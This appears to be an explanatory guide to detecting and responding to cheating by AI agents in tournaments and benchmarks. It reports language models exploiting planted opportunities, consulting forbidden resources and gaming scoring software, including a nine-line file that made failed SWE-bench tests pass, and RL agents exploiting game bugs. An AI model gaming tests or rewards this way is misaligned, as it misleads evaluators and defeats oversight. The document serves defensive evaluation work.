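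A clean result with one planted value is weak evidence about other values. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in every episode of a creative-writing task in which it could find another candidate's work. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

An agent might also behave well because it recognises the bait. Across the benchmark, however, models cheated in 75% of episodes in which they voiced a suspicion that somebody was testing their honesty, and in 62% of the others. A model that explores more is probably more likely both to find the bait and to become suspicious, so the difference does not show that suspicion encourages cheating.

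### Reading code and logs

Before the tournament, somebody should look for ways to cheat in the engine's code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this kind of review for AI benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to find where the scoring software handles data that a contestant controls. The agent then checks for eight types of flaw and writes a program that tries to get a high score without doing the task. If the program works, it shows that the flaw can be exploited in practice.

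BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, a nine-line file made failed tests count as passed. Some of the flaws would be just as damaging in a game engine, although these benchmarks are not games between agents. In some cases the contestant shared an environment with the scoring software, and in others it could reach the answers.

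Wang and colleagues also alternated between attacking and repairing four of the benchmarks. The share of tasks on which BenchJack could cheat fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two benchmarks it reached zero within three repairs. A different attacker might still be able to cheat on the repaired benchmarks.

Reviewing the entries is harder. An organizer can search conventional programs for calls that inspect the engine's memory, open files or read the clock. But an author can disguise such calls, and Multicore's false clone in the Darwin Game showed that a program can behave very differently from how it looks. Nobody can review a language model line by line, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers.

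Logs of what an agent did are therefore more useful for language models. The engine's side should record the files each agent opens, its network connections and the processes it starts, and store these records where the agent cannot change them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, built an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. In some cybersecurity tasks, the tool found models that had crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

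NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it found three cases of GPT-5 using a solution from the internet, one case of o3 doing so, and none for the other models. If an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 matches and an organiser reads 50 transcripts at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the ten.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found higher rates in its own cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried, but Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted opportunities than newer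 models and used fewer of those they discovered. GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of their photo-location tasks, so an organiser should not exempt older models from review.

Logs have the same weakness as planted values, because the organiser has to decide in advance what to record. A list of opened files would not show that an agent had measured its opponent's thinking time or checked the free space on a shared disk.

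### What the scores can prove

Scores do not depend on knowing the channel, but they provide clear evidence only against the right opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that opponent chooses uniformly at random, using a generator that nobody can predict. An honest agent then wins, ties and loses a third of its rounds each, whatever its strategy. Its expected score is 0, and the variance of one round is

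(1/3) × 1² + (1/3) × 0² + (1/3) × (−1)² = 2/3

Over 1,000 rounds the variance is about 667, so the standard deviation is about 26 points. An agent that knows the next move in a fraction of rounds, and wins those, gains one point for each:

| Rounds in which the agent knows the next move | Expected score per match | Standard deviations above 0 | Matches needed to average four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 38.7 | 1 |
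| 20% | 200 | 7.7 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4 | 107 |

A perfect score proves that the agent could predict the moves, since an honest agent would achieve one with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁷. It doesn't show how the agent predicted them. Nostradamus cracked the random number generator, but an agent that read the engine's memory would get the same score.

A result two standard deviations above chance is not enough to accuse anyone. If 43 honest entries each play one match against the random player, about one will exceed that level by luck. The chance that any of them exceeds four standard deviations is about 1 in 700. This stricter threshold protects honest competitors but misses some cheats. Even after five matches, an agent that knows 5% of the moves would fall short of it more than a third of the time.

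The organiser can detect a leak slightly sooner by counting only wins. Knowing 1% of the moves raises the win rate from 33.3% to 34%, a difference that reaches four standard deviations after 80 matches instead of 107. But an author who expects this test can evade it by making the agent cheat only against opponents that don't play randomly.

A high score against a predictable opponent can come from either skill or a leak. An honest agent can win every round against a program that always plays rock. Greenberg averaged 288 points against the other bots, which is what an otherwise random agent would average if it knew 29% of their moves in advance.

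An organiser who suspects a leak through a particular channel can close that channel and rerun the same matches with the same seeds. If the agent's average score falls sharply, the channel probably mattered. Both sets must run under the same conditions. Gao and colleagues note that running many Werewolf games at once can make calls to the language model fail, and that the moves substituted for the failed calls may hurt one side more than the other.

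Gao and colleagues' results also show how hard it can be to explain a change in the score. In 200 pairs of games with matching seeds, the villagers' side won 20.5% of the time without the software's estimates of who the werewolves were, and 39% when all the models received them. Yet the models' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers' side. They therefore do not claim that the content of the estimates caused the improvement. A tournament judge should be just as careful when explaining why an entry's win rate has nearly doubled.

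### Leaks that training finds by itself

A learned agent can exploit a leak that neither its author nor the organiser has noticed. Suppose the engine sends each agent a list of numbers, and one that should be blank contains leftover data about the opponent's hand. The agent tries many slightly different ways of playing, and training reinforces those that win. Those that use the leftover data win more often, so the agent learns to rely on it, while its author sees only that the agent is improving.

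Researchers have documented the same process with faults in a game's physics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, so that the seekers never saw them. The researchers fixed this and then saw the kind of strategies they had hoped for, such as using ramps to get over walls. But the seekers eventually found another fault, which let them ride on top of boxes to get past the hiders' forts. After one exploit is fixed, agents may therefore just find another with further training.

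Organisers can use this tendency to search for leaks. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test level with a missing collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops a character from walking through an object. A scripted agent followed its planned route and missed the gap, while a trained agent learned to use it as a shortcut.

An organiser could search for information leaks in a similar way by training an agent to play rock-paper-scissors against a uniformly random opponent. Honest play averages zero, so if the agent's average score rises clearly above zero and stays there, the agent has found a way to predict the moves. The organiser doesn't have to list the possible channels first, but the agent must receive the signal and train for long enough to learn its meaning. In games where legitimate skill matters more, the organiser could instead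 reward the agent for guessing a hidden card, and compare its guesses with the best ones possible from the permitted information.

### Judging a breach nobody had foreseen

An organiser may establish that an agent's moves depend on hidden information without knowing how the agent gets it. The organiser can then close one suspected channel at a time and repeat the substitution test until the difference disappears. If it never does, the information is reaching the agent through a channel nobody has thought of, or through more than one at once.

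Establishing what an agent's author intended is harder still. If the agent was trained, its author may be as surprised by the breach as the organiser is. A substitution test gives the same result whether the breach was an accident or deliberate fraud. Planted values, source code and the agent's recorded reasoning may help distinguish the two.

Competitors can also argue that no rule prohibited what they did, which is a reasonable defence if the instructions were unclear. For example, Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which a model played chess against Stockfish and could reach a second engine. The original instructions described the test as measuring the ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". With those instructions, GPT-6 Astra consulted the second engine in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. The rates fell to 15% and 0% when the researchers instead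 told the models that they wanted to measure the models' chess ability with other players.

Clearer rules won't stop every agent. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score across the ten categories of *CheatBench* from 47% to 3%, but it reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. The organiser still needs to decide what to do when an agent cheats anyway.

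### Choosing a response

The best default is to close the channel and rerun the tournament, because then the organiser does not have to decide who is to blame. Developers of learned agents may need time to retrain them first, since an agent that relied on the leak may play badly without it. The organiser should also repeat the leak tests, in case the repair has opened another channel.

A rerun should normally include every match. Rodionov followed a similar rule for technical failures in his July study of puzzle games. If one of the 25 games in a set failed beyond recovery, he discarded the whole set and started again. This happened once, when a computer restarted before half of a set had finished. Agents that struggle take longer, so their games are more likely to be interrupted. Replacing only the interrupted games would give struggling agents a second chance and raise the average score.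 Rerunning only the disputed matches in a tournament can cause a similar bias if competitors complain mainly about matches they lost.

Voiding matches takes less work and works well if the organiser can tell from the logs exactly which ones the leak affected. In a round robin, removing all of one entry's matches leaves the others with the same set of opponents. Removing only some of them is less fair, because one competitor may lose an easy win while another keeps it. If the organiser cannot tell which matches were clean, discarding them all is safer. Rodionov did this after finding only one clear case of an agent obtaining outside information, and kept the record of that run public for others to examine.

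Disqualification is appropriate when a competitor deliberately broke a clear rule. It deters others, which a rerun alone does not, but a mistaken accusation can do lasting harm. The organiser should therefore have direct evidence, such as code that searches the engine's memory. A high score or a single opened file is not enough. The organiser should also let the competitor respond before announcing a decision. If an honest author's agent learned to use a leak, the organiser can remove its results without accusing the author of cheating.

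An open class like Billings's also encourages competitors to report ingenious exploits that no rule clearly prohibited. The organiser still has to correct the main results. An open class also needs its own limits, since an entry that attacks the tournament computer could damage everyone's matches.

The remaining option is to allow the channel for everyone, which makes sense if closing it is impractical and the information does not ruin the game. For example, an organiser who cannot hide thinking times could include them in every agent's observation. Honest competitors would then no longer be at a disadvantage, and authors could disguise their programs' timing. The tournament would partly test how well agents use and conceal timing, so the organiser should announce the change before a new tournament rather than apply it to existing results. Some information, such as an opponent's next move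 in rock-paper-scissors, would ruin the game even if every player had it, and should not be allowed.
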